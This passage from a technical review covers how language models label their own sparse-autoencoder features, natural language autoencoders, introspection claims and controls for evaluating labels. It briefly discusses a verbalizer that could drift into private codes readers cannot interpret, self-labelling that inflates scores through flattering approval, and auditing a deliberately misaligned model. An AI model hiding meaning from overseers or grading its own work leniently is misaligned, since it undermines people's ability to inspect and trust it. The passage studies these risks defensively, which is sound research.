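The subject model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the features came from publicly available autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer. As in SelfIE, the team inserted a feature's direction into a prompt in place of a token's embedding and asked what it meant, but Li and colleagues first trained each labeller to produce features' existing labels from Neuronpedia. The training loss was

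$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v,\ \ell)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the feature's direction, $\ell$ is its layer, $E$ is the reference label, and $p$ is the probability the labeller gives that label. The matrix $\Pi_\ell$ converts directions from layer $\ell$ of the subject model into the labeller's own activation space. The researchers trained this matrix along with the labeller and left it out for labellers that could take the directions unconverted.

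They compared five labellers:

- Llama 3.1 8B itself
- Llama 3 8B, its predecessor, with the same architecture and very similar training
- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model after further training to follow instructions
- Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from the same series
- Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba

For the 70B model, the team tried both a conversion matrix that started from random numbers and one they first trained on ordinary text to turn the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's.

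The test used 1,550 features that the labellers had not seen in training. GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each new label matched the reference label. A simulator, trained to predict activations from a label, gave a second score. The researchers also asked the labellers to describe full activations, the complete residual-stream vectors at particular tokens of web text. No reference labels exist for these, so only the simulator could score them. All scores are out of 100.

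| Labeller | Agreement with reference labels | Simulator score, features | Simulator score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random conversion | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained conversion | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
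| Llama 3.1 8B without training (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

The subject model agreed with the reference labels more often than Qwen3-8B did, and its score on full activations was more than twice as high. The 70B model was larger, but its size did not make up for its being an outsider. The subject model also needed fewer examples to learn. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of those available, it reached 71% of its final agreement score (about 54 points), while Qwen reached 35% of its own (about 25 points).

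These advantages matter to anyone who needs labels. For example, a lab with a new autoencoder could pay for ordinary labels on a small sample of its features and have the subject model label the rest.

### Understanding or translation

The close relatives did about as well as the model itself. Llama 3 8B scored within a point of it on all three measures in the table, and the Instruct version scored slightly higher than the model itself on agreement. Self-knowledge shouldn't extend to a predecessor. Li and colleagues suggest that labelling performance depends on how similar the labeller's activations are to the subject model's. They measured this with the dot product between the two models' activations on the same text. Llama 3 8B scored 97%, the Instruct version 85%, the 70B model with its pre-trained conversion 21%, and Qwen close to zero. Labelling performance generally followed the same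 order, although the 70B model did better on features than its similarity would predict.

In a second experiment, with Gemma 2 9B as the subject, the model's Instruct version was the best labeller, with an agreement score of 57. Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34. The Instruct version's activations differ a little from the subject's, but following instructions better evidently mattered more.

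The two 70B results help separate understanding from translation, because they use the same labeller and differ only in the starting point of the conversion. On agreement, the 70B model was 12.3 points behind the subject model with a random start and 2.1 points behind with the pre-trained conversion, so better translation removed over four fifths of the gap. On full activations, it removed a little over half.

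Translation could account for a model's entire advantage over an outsider in labelling its own features. Suppose someone copies the subject model, scrambles the axes of the copy's activation space with an invertible matrix $R$, and adjusts its weights to compensate. The two models behave identically, but a concept with direction $v$ in the original has direction $Rv$ in the copy. If a researcher inserts $v$ into the copy unconverted, the copy will treat it as some other concept, or as none. If the researcher inserts $Rv$, the copy will write exactly the label that the original would have written for $v$. The copy is an outsider that has the same information about the feature as the original and lacks only the conversion.

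Real models differ in more than their axes, but the scores on full activation vectors suggest that much of the outsiders' difficulty came from poor conversion. Qwen and both versions of the 70B model did worse on these vectors than a method that copies the label of the most similar training feature. They had learned to convert and describe the directions of autoencoder features, and this did not carry over well to full activation vectors. Llama 3.1 8B needed no conversion and scored 43.3 before any training.

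Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the self-explanation advantage follows from the architecture, because a model necessarily computes in its own representational space, while a different model must first be aligned with that space. They don't regard the advantage as evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. That, they say, also requires second-order computation, in which some of the model's internal states represent other internal states. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is too long. Such a rule could be very accurate without monitoring the state as such.

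Despite their argument, a labeller that reads directions more accurately still has a practical advantage, because it will find the right words for more of the interpretable units. But closely related models can provide most of the same benefit, so the advantage isn't a reason to insist on using the subject model itself. Using a related model still carries the risk of shared mistakes.

### Agreeing with an outsider's labels

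The agreement score has a more basic limitation, which is that Neuronpedia's labels came from an outside labeller that read top activations. A score of 76 therefore measures how well a labeller reproduces those labels. If the subject model reported something true about a feature that the outside labeller had missed, its score would fall.

The trained labeller sometimes scored zero for a correct label because the reference label was poor. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", but its reference label described technical terms related to computational processes. The labeller correctly wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts" and received a zero. Li and colleagues read 100 labels with a score of zero and attributed only about 28% to unexplained errors by the labeller. They attributed about 44% to poor reference labels, 18% to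 features that are almost never active, and 11% to mistakes by the judge.

The subject model's labels got a simulator score of 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the reference labels. This score does not use the reference labels as its standard. One explanation for the difference is that the subject model's labels are better. A labeller trained on many thousands of noisy examples can learn the general relation between directions and meanings and so avoid some of the mistakes in those examples, just as a line fitted to scattered measurements can be closer to the truth than any single measurement.

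The other explanation is that the new labels suit the simulator better. The team trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels too, so most of its training was on that catalogue's typical phrasing. A labeller trained on the same catalogue will tend to write typical phrases, while the original labels include odd ones. The new labels could therefore score higher without being more informative to a human reader. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, though the error analysis makes it likely that at least some of the new labels are improvements. Either way, the 70B model with the pre-trained conversion scored 45.2, so a labeller didn't have to be the subject model to beat the reference labels.

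### Leaving the model frozen

Training a model to label its own features changes its weights, so the labeller is no longer quite the model under study. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid this by freezing the model and training only a small adapter that adjusts the direction before insertion. They argue that this is the safest way to preserve whatever privileged access exists. The simplest useful adapter is

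$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $h$ is the direction, $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector with as many entries as the model's activations. For Llama 3.1 8B that makes 4,097 trained numbers, against 8 billion in the model.

The vector $b$ is the same for every feature, so it can't supply information about individual features. Yet it accounts for about 85% of the reduction in training loss (measured on held-out features) that the best adapter achieved. Pepper and colleagues found that with a zero vector as input, the adapter led the model to write generic labels in the style of the training data, and that training on labels in capitals produced labels in capitals. Most of the reduction in loss therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer to give. A much larger adapter, with 16.8 million trained parameters, largely memorised the training labels and did worse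 on new features than a medium-sized one.

To test the labels, the researchers had a model write text from each one and measured how often the text activated the feature. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best adapter's labels succeeded 70% of the time and the original labels 50%. This comparison favors the adapter, because the researchers selected from six different adapter labels per feature but repeated the same original label six times. When they used the original label plus five paraphrases instead, its success rate rose to 60%. The adapter still had a clear lead, but it fell from 20 percentage points to 10.

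A detection test gave a less consistent result. The adapters again did better than the original labels on the 70B model, but on Llama 3.1 8B the best adapter only tied with them, scoring 0.722 out of a perfect 1.

In some cases the improvement is obvious. One feature shared its original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with 50 other features, and that label activated it 2% of the time. With the adapter, the model wrote "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", which activated the feature every time. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for effect, but 30 of the 4,541 validation features in one 8B autoencoder showed a similarly extreme improvement.

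The researchers also tried the method on activations from prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", a model may first identify Plato. Among 500 such prompts that the model answered correctly, the adapter named the intermediate person or thing for 91%, compared with 56% for the untrained method. But the researchers generated descriptions at every layer and token, and counted a prompt as a success if any one of them named the intermediate.

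A labeller's own knowledge also causes trouble here. The model could have recovered *The Republic* from the activation and added Plato while writing the description, as the experiments by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues would lead us to expect. Linear probes, which map activations to the closest match in a fixed list, found the intermediate answer for 86% of the prompts. A probe can't recall who wrote a book, so its result is somewhat better evidence that the answer was in the activations, although Plato may just be the closest match to anything about *The Republic*. The result also shows that a simple outside tool can find most of the intermediate answers.

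### Training only the later layers

*SAEVerbalizer* takes a middle course by freezing the model up to the layer that the feature comes from and training the layers after it. It adds the feature's direction to the activations at that layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at the tokens that receive the direction, and $\alpha$ controls its strength. Because the earlier layers don't change, the direction keeps its place in the original model's activation space. The training data were Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter, with 12,000 to 48,000 per autoencoder.

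The score is the percentage of new features for which a judge model rates the new label as agreeing with the reference. The table gives results for the earliest and latest layers tested in three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using 12,000 training labels.

| Model | Earliest layer tested | Latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 25% |

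Scores rise with model size, but the features change along with the labeller, so the table doesn't show that self-understanding in particular improves with size. The drop in later layers could mean that a direction needs to pass through many layers before the model can describe it. It could also mean that labels based on input text suit late features poorly, because those features have more to do with the model's next word. According to the paper, a label that agrees with these references isn't necessarily correct.

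*SAEVerbalizer* can also label another model's features. An adapter learns to convert activations from the 1B or 4B model into the 27B model's activation space, using ordinary text run through both models. The adapter then converts a feature's direction, and the 27B model labels it without having seen any labels for the smaller model's features. This method treats the need for conversion as the only difference between an outsider and an insider. The models come from one family and split text into tokens the same way, so conversion between unrelated models may be harder.

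### Natural language autoencoders

All the methods above learn from existing labels, so they inherit the assumptions of whoever wrote them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that replaces the reference label with a reconstruction test. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. If $h$ is the activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

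$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. Without further training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers first trained both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source text, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

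This is the fullest form of self-labelling, because the labeller and scorer are both copies of the subject model and train together. The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. If the verbalizer wrote "cat" for every activation about dogs, and the reconstructor learned to turn "cat" back into the dog activation, the score would be just as good. The initial training on summaries and a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer can drift discourage such codes. The descriptions read as ordinary English and even keep the layout of Claude's summaries, but the FVE doesn't measure whether the words mean what a reader takes them to mean.

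Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for checks outside the loop. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's description mentioned a coming rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the subject model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model used, because the ordinary subject model wrote the new ending. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

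In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

The descriptions also contain false statements. Given a text about a dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that a claim repeated across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. They advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by other means. Errors that fit the theme are to be expected from a labeller that fills gaps from its own knowledge, and they are hard to spot when the reader has no text to check them against.

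### Predicting behaviour

If models have privileged access to their own workings, that access should help them predict what they will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) with thousands of claims about unexpected behaviour. Each claim states that a particular edit to a prompt will change a behaviour, and the researchers made the edit to check whether it did. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misread what a function called `randomNum(max, min)` would return, but it did so in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`.

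Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and the experiment was then repeated with claims about Llama. Neither model beat the other at predicting its own behaviour, although a model with useful information about itself beyond what the training data contained should have done so.

The descriptions of activations didn't help an outside predictor either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and let it consult a natural language autoencoder, labelled autoencoder features, or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these worked better than the transcript alone. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit had an effect. Karvonen and colleagues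 re-examined four published case studies of natural language autoencoders, including the language switching, and report that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders helped agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Karvonen and colleagues think such implanted behaviours are easier to find because they show up as concepts with no source in the prompt.

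Other apparent successes at self-report have also had simpler explanations. In one kind of experiment, researchers sort sentences into two groups by a model's own activations, show the model some examples, and ask it to sort new ones. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input words did as well or better. In another, researchers add a concept's direction to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. Barez and colleagues regard success on this test as the most direct evidence for privileged access. But two models that had passed it also often reported an injected thought when Singh and colleagues left their activations alone and told them in the prompt that they were obsessed with something. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual without distinguishing its source. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged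 access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

Li, Guo and colleagues found that two models each predicted their own behaviour better than the other did. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "The answer is B", and trained labellers to predict how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 83% of the time, against 58% for Llama 3.1 8B predicting Qwen. When Llama was the subject, it scored 64% and Qwen 57%. This advantage is harder to explain by a shared activation space, because the task uses only text and no vector needs converting. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models and are unsure why their result differs. They suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that a model needs more training data before an advantage can appear on varied tasks.

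Self-simulation could also explain the difference. To predict its answer without the hint, a model can answer the question itself, while an outsider has to predict what another model would choose. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation counts as privileged access, though not as introspection in their stronger sense. Self-simulation is less useful for the claims in Karvonen and colleagues' test, which concern how often a behaviour occurs over many responses to an edited prompt. It also works only for questions the model can answer by doing the task itself, so the hint result is weak evidence about whether a model can say what one of its features represents.

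## Tests that separate a good label from a flattering one

In a crossed design, two models each label the units of both, which separates the effect of self-labelling from ordinary differences between the models. Suppose model A labels and scores 500 of its own units and 500 of model B's, and B does the same with the same 1,000 units. These results are invented:

| | A's units that pass | B's units that pass |
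|---|---|---|
| A labels and scores | 80% | 74% |
| B labels and scores | 70% | 76% |

On A's units alone, self-labelling seems to add 10 points, because A passes 80% of them and B only 70%. On B's units it seems to add 2. Both figures are distorted by a general difference between the labellers. A passes 77% of all the units and B 73%, so A is either more skilled or more lenient by 4 points. That makes self-labelling look better on A's units and worse on B's. Averaging the two comparisons cancels it:

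$$\frac{(80 - 70) + (76 - 74)}{2} = 6$$

If one model's units were easier to label, that would cancel too, since each subtraction compares two labellers on the same units.

Small samples can hide an effect of this size. If we treat the four percentages as separate samples, the 6-point advantage has a margin of error of about 4 points. With 100 units from each model instead of 500, the margin would be 8 or 9 points, and the advantage could easily be due to chance. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because both models label the same units. The models should also come from different families. A model from the same family as A would share many of A's mistakes and most of A's ability to read its own activations, so the measured difference could be close to zero even if self-labelling had a large effect.

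### Better labels or an easier test

The 6-point difference could mean that models write better labels for their own interpretable units, or that they accept more bad labels for the uninterpretable ones. Averaging out differences in skill doesn't show which is happening, because either change can raise the measured share by the same amount. In the earlier example, both led to 58%.

A third model, C, from an unrelated family, can help tell good labels from flattering ones. C is given the labels without being told who wrote them, and uses them to predict where each unit is active in passages that neither labeller has seen. Its predictions are then checked against the recorded activations. A label that passed only because its writer approved of it loses that advantage. Some of the inactive passages should closely resemble active ones, since a label that is too broad can score perfectly against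 random text. People should then rate a sample of the labels, also without knowing who wrote them, in case C shares the labellers' mistakes or understands their wording in a way that readers don't.

If A's labels for A's units still beat B's by about 6 points under these conditions, and B's labels have a similar advantage on B's units, self-labelling has produced better labels. That would not prove privileged access, because a model labelling from its own activation vectors also has the simpler advantage of not having to convert them. If the advantage shrinks to a point or so, most of it was inflation. If it persists with C but not with people, the labels may be useful to models but mislead people.

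*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) made a similar comparison using explanations of judgements about social bias. It had language models rank the explanations, some of which they had written themselves, and compared the rank each model gave its own with the average rank the other models gave them. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o ranked their own explanations higher than the other models did. Because all the models ranked the same texts, better writing alone doesn't explain the gap. But there were no recorded activations to check the rankings against, so the result can't show whose preference was right.

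### Giving a unit the wrong label

Another control is to shuffle the labels among the units and score them again. If the scores barely fall, the original scores are weak evidence that the labels fit their units.

Chen combines this with rules that don't use the label. He counts a score as evidence about a label only if it beats every such rule on the same passages and the score with a shuffled label does not. Most of Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so 91% of the activating ones peak on the ninth token. A rule that predicts activity only on the ninth token has an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of generating text, scored only 0.48 using the labels.

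Chen then cut new 64-token passages at random positions, so the peak could fall anywhere. The score for always picking the centre dropped to 0.003. Jev scored 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.19 and 0.02. These scores are lower than those on the stored passages but are much better evidence that the labels contain information about the features.

A simulation score can also be a less precise test than readers assume, because predictions can score fairly high by separating active passages from inactive ones, without identifying which tokens matter. In OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data, each neuron's test set mixes strongly activating passages with random ones. Chen assigned every token its passage's true average activation, which no real scorer would know. Over 400 neurons, these predictions scored 0.29, while GPT-4's token-by-token simulations scored 0.16.

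Chen did not find that these flaws had changed any published ranking of features or autoencoders. In a test on 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored passages agreed more closely with its scores on the new ones than with the centre rule's scores. But the test was weak. When Chen planted a centre cue in half of the features, the test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts.

### Exchanging the labeller and the scorer

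Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, swapped the labeller and the scorer while testing a correction to autoencoder training. In many language models, a few very large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from many different sets of features, so the set changes from one training run to the next. These arbitrary features often rank among the most important, measured by how much the model's predictions worsen when a feature is set to zero. The correction removes the direction before training and adds it back afterwards.

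The researchers tested whether this made the 100 most important features easier to label by having two models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, score each other's labels. The scorer saw up to 50 passages that activated the feature and up to 50 that didn't. Those that didn't were either random or near-misses, which activated a different feature with a similar direction. The table shows how much the correction changed the average detection score (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5.

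| Subject model | Qwen labels, random text | Qwen labels, near-misses | Mistral labels, random text | Mistral labels, near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.05 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +0.19 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
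| Gemma-2-2B | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

With random text, the change has the same sign in both directions for all eight subject models, so the finding that the correction helps in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen doesn't depend on which model labels. The size of the gain does depend on the labeller. For GPT-2 it is five times larger when Qwen labels, mainly because the uncorrected features scored 0.47 in that direction and 0.67 in the other. With near-misses, even the sign is less certain. The gains for GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B disappear when Mistral labels, which a test in only one direction with random text would not have shown.

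One of the subject models, Qwen-2.5-7B, belongs to the same family as one of the labellers, which allows a rough check for family bias. The researchers also tested 100 randomly chosen features per model. For those from the uncorrected Qwen-2.5-7B autoencoder, the score was 0.025 higher when Qwen labelled than when Mistral did. The average difference for the other seven subject models was 0.037, so Qwen showed no special advantage in labelling features from a model in its own family. This doesn't rule out a family effect, because Qwen was the scorer whenever it wasn't the labeller, and an advantage in one role could have offset an advantage in the other.

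The exchange can't measure the effect of mistakes shared by labeller and scorer either, because no model did both jobs. Measuring it would take two more arrangements, one with Qwen in both roles and one with Mistral in both. A full test of self-labelling would cross two subject models, two labellers and two scorers, for eight combinations.

### When several labellers agree

Researchers can also ask several models to label the same feature and trust the labels on which they agree. DECODE, a diagnostic tool from Kim and colleagues, does this with three models. It splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. If each model writes one phrase, the agreement score is 1 when all three phrases match and 1/3 when only two do.

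DECODE also gives every label three scores. Two come from fuzzing and detection. The third measures whether a numerical representation of the label is closer to the activating passages than to random ones, without using a language model as a judge. Kim and colleagues added the scores because a shared bias might make labellers agree.

Suppose each of three labellers is right about 70% of features. If their mistakes are independent, and two wrong labels match one time in ten, fewer than one unanimous label in a thousand will be wrong. But suppose that for 15% of features, the passages that activate the feature most strongly mislead all three labellers into giving the same wrong label, and that mistakes on the other features are independent. Each labeller can still be right 70% of the time overall, but about 24% of unanimous labels will be wrong. Adding a fourth labeller with the same weakness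 would raise that percentage, because it would sometimes disagree when the other three were right but would always repeat the shared mistake.

The labellers in DECODE could share such a weakness, because they all worked from passages that activated the feature. The tool therefore has people assign some of the final categories by hand. Three experts each spent about two hours with it and categorised between 85 and 106 features. A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to the remaining features. The resulting shares of well-explained features were 51%, 46% and 45%, but similar totals can hide a good deal of disagreement about individual features. The totals also depend mostly on the classifier, which did much worse than the experts on the reference set of 233 hard cases. The experts' own decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1 (averaged over the five categories), while the classifier's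 scored 0.23 to 0.29.

Pooling all three experts' decisions gave a score of 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each expert's complete results. Most of this gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human decisions. The experts disagreed mainly because some were stricter than others about what counted as well explained.

By comparing two features' passages, an expert found a kind of fault that no score for a single label could have revealed. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. A label such as "references to 'state'" was accurate, but it did not show the arbitrary boundary between the two features.

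The order in which people see the evidence also affects their decisions. One expert read the models' shared phrases before the passages, and later reversed three decisions as a result. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the passages first, so that people form their own interpretation before seeing the labels.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

One way to avoid the problems with labels is to test units without them. In an intruder test, a judge sees several passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used four activating passages and one intruder, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. The intruder activated other features but not the one being tested. Paulo and Belrose marked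 the active tokens in the four passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

They served as the human judges themselves and tested 56 features from autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top of the activation range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

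Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores, and the humans mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that Claude was not finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. A flattering judge would have scored higher than the humans. But Claude was judging features from SmolLM2, an unrelated model, so the result doesn't show how a model would judge its own features.

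The four larger models tested agreed more with one another (correlations of 0.85 to 0.91) than with people (0.77 to 0.84). Shared bias could explain this, but random error in the human scores is a simpler explanation. People judged only 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature, while the models judged 100, so the human scores contain more random error, which lowers any correlation with them.

A high score doesn't establish that a unit has one meaning. Suppose a unit is active equally often on cats and cars, and a judge can always tell which passages match. If the four activating passages are all about one subject, or two are about cats and two about cars, the intruder is the only passage without a partner and the judge finds it. If they split three to one, two passages have no partner and the judge has to guess between them. A three-to-one split happens half the time, so the judge is right 75%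 of the time, which is above the human average of 65% even though the unit is polysemantic.

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. If most features had a single meaning and were simply on or off, strong and weak activations would look alike and the judge would do no better than chance, which is 20%. With four passages from the top of the range and an intruder from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With four from the bottom and an intruder from the top, it was right only about 13% of the time. It may have been picking whichever passage seemed least clear, though the paper doesn't test this.

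A judge can also do well by using a superficial pattern. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports intruder tests on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw short stretches of protein with the active amino acids highlighted, and was right in 34.3% of 5,640 trials. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36.3%. Of the 17 features that passed with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. These scores are therefore weak evidence that Claude recognised anything about the protein's structure or function, beyond the amino acids themselves. The prompt had asked Claude to start with the amino acids, which may have contributed to this result. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids as the other examples, and having people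 assess the features.

The judge's settings can matter as much as the features. When Jedryszek and Crook tested Claude, the judge, on 20 features with a known answer, it was right 17% of the time with answers limited to 16 tokens and 97% of the time with a limit of 512. Without those known cases, the low scores would have looked like evidence that the features were uninterpretable.

Their check on labels is stronger, because it relies on existing biological records. A separate request to Claude produced a label for each feature. One label described the places where a protein binds zinc, so the researchers predicted that the feature would be active unusually often at recorded zinc-binding sites. They compared those sites only with other occurrences of the same amino acids, so a feature that responded only to an amino acid would fail. The records supported 11 of the 16 claims about context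 that they could test. One zinc feature passed this check although it had failed the intruder test. Language has no comparable database for most concepts, but where one exists, researchers can test a label without relying on a model's output.

### Similarity scores for images

For units in vision models, a formula can replace the judge. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a monosemanticity score, now often called MonoScore, that measures how alike a unit's activating images are. They report that it agreed with human perception in a large study. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest activation in the dataset is 0 and its highest is 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the similarity of images $n$ and $m$. Then

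$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's activations on the two images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on each of two cat pictures, 0.5 on a car and 0 on everything else. If the cats have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the car, the score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55. Without the car, it would be 0.9.

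The similarities come from another network, an image encoder that turns each picture into a list of numbers. The encoder determines which images count as alike, even though no model writes or grades a label. If it gives muffins and small brown dogs similar numbers, a unit that responds to both will get a high score. When the encoder is also the subject model, the same mistake can produce both the unit and its high score, which makes the test circular in a different way.

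Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came close to this arrangement in *MonoLoss*. They made the score fast enough to compute during training, then trained networks to raise it. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT-B/32, and took all the image similarities from a frozen copy of CLIP-ViT-B/32. The CLIP network was therefore trained to raise a score computed using an earlier version of itself. The researchers acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the encoder and suggest combining several encoders in future.

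They also ran an independent check on autoencoder features using ImageNet, a collection of images that people have sorted into 1,000 classes. Class purity is the share of a feature's activating images that belong to the most common class among them. Training on the score raised purity in all 12 combinations of encoder and autoencoder design, in the best case from 0.15 to 0.72. The training had therefore done more than exploit the way the encoder measures similarity. But the gains varied, and in one design purity stayed below 0.08 with every encoder. Purity also depends on how ImageNet divides its classes. Many breeds of dog have separate classes, so a good feature for dogs in general would score badly.

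A higher average can also come with worse scores for some features. With one encoder, the strongest reward improved the better half of the features but left nearly 40% of all features with a score of zero. MonoScore also doesn't measure sensitivity, so a feature active on only a few very similar cats can score as well as one active on every cat.

There is less reason to rely on such similarities for text. Paulo and Belrose tried a related test with a small text encoder, and its scores correlated at only 0.48 with human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. They suspect the encoder gave too little weight to the particular tokens on which a feature was active.

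### What a paper should report

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for label scores: the collection of text, the number of activating passages and how the researchers chose them, the number of random draws, the name and version of the labeller, and at least one measure of stability. The scorer is missing from the list, perhaps because they used the same one throughout. For a claim about self-labelling, its name is as important as the labeller's.

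To test stability, van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the whole procedure with new random draws. The scores pass if their intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the highest-scoring features from two draws overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The overlap requirement is lenient, since with 250 features and lists of ten, two lists that share a single feature already pass. They call these thresholds a minimum condition for comparing scores, and don't claim that stable scores are correct.

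Chen recommends that researchers cut test passages at random positions, mark tokens in inactive passages the same way as in active ones, and publish the score of the best rule that ignores the label. For simulation, Chen recommends that they also report how well the predictions rank tokens within a passage.

An interpretable share needs some further details, because it turns many scores into a single percentage:

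| What to report | What a reader can then work out |
|---|---|
| How the researchers sampled units, and how many were dead or untestable | Which units the percentage describes |
| The pass mark, and the range of activations tested | Whether a different standard would change the result |
| The subject model, labeller and scorer, and any family ties between them | Whether self-labelling could have affected the share |
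| The share with an unrelated labeller, and with an unrelated scorer | How much the result depends on either model |
| The share with near-misses, with shuffled labels and on an untrained network | How easily the test can be passed |
| How many labels people checked, and whether they saw the passages first | How far human judgement supports the models' verdict |

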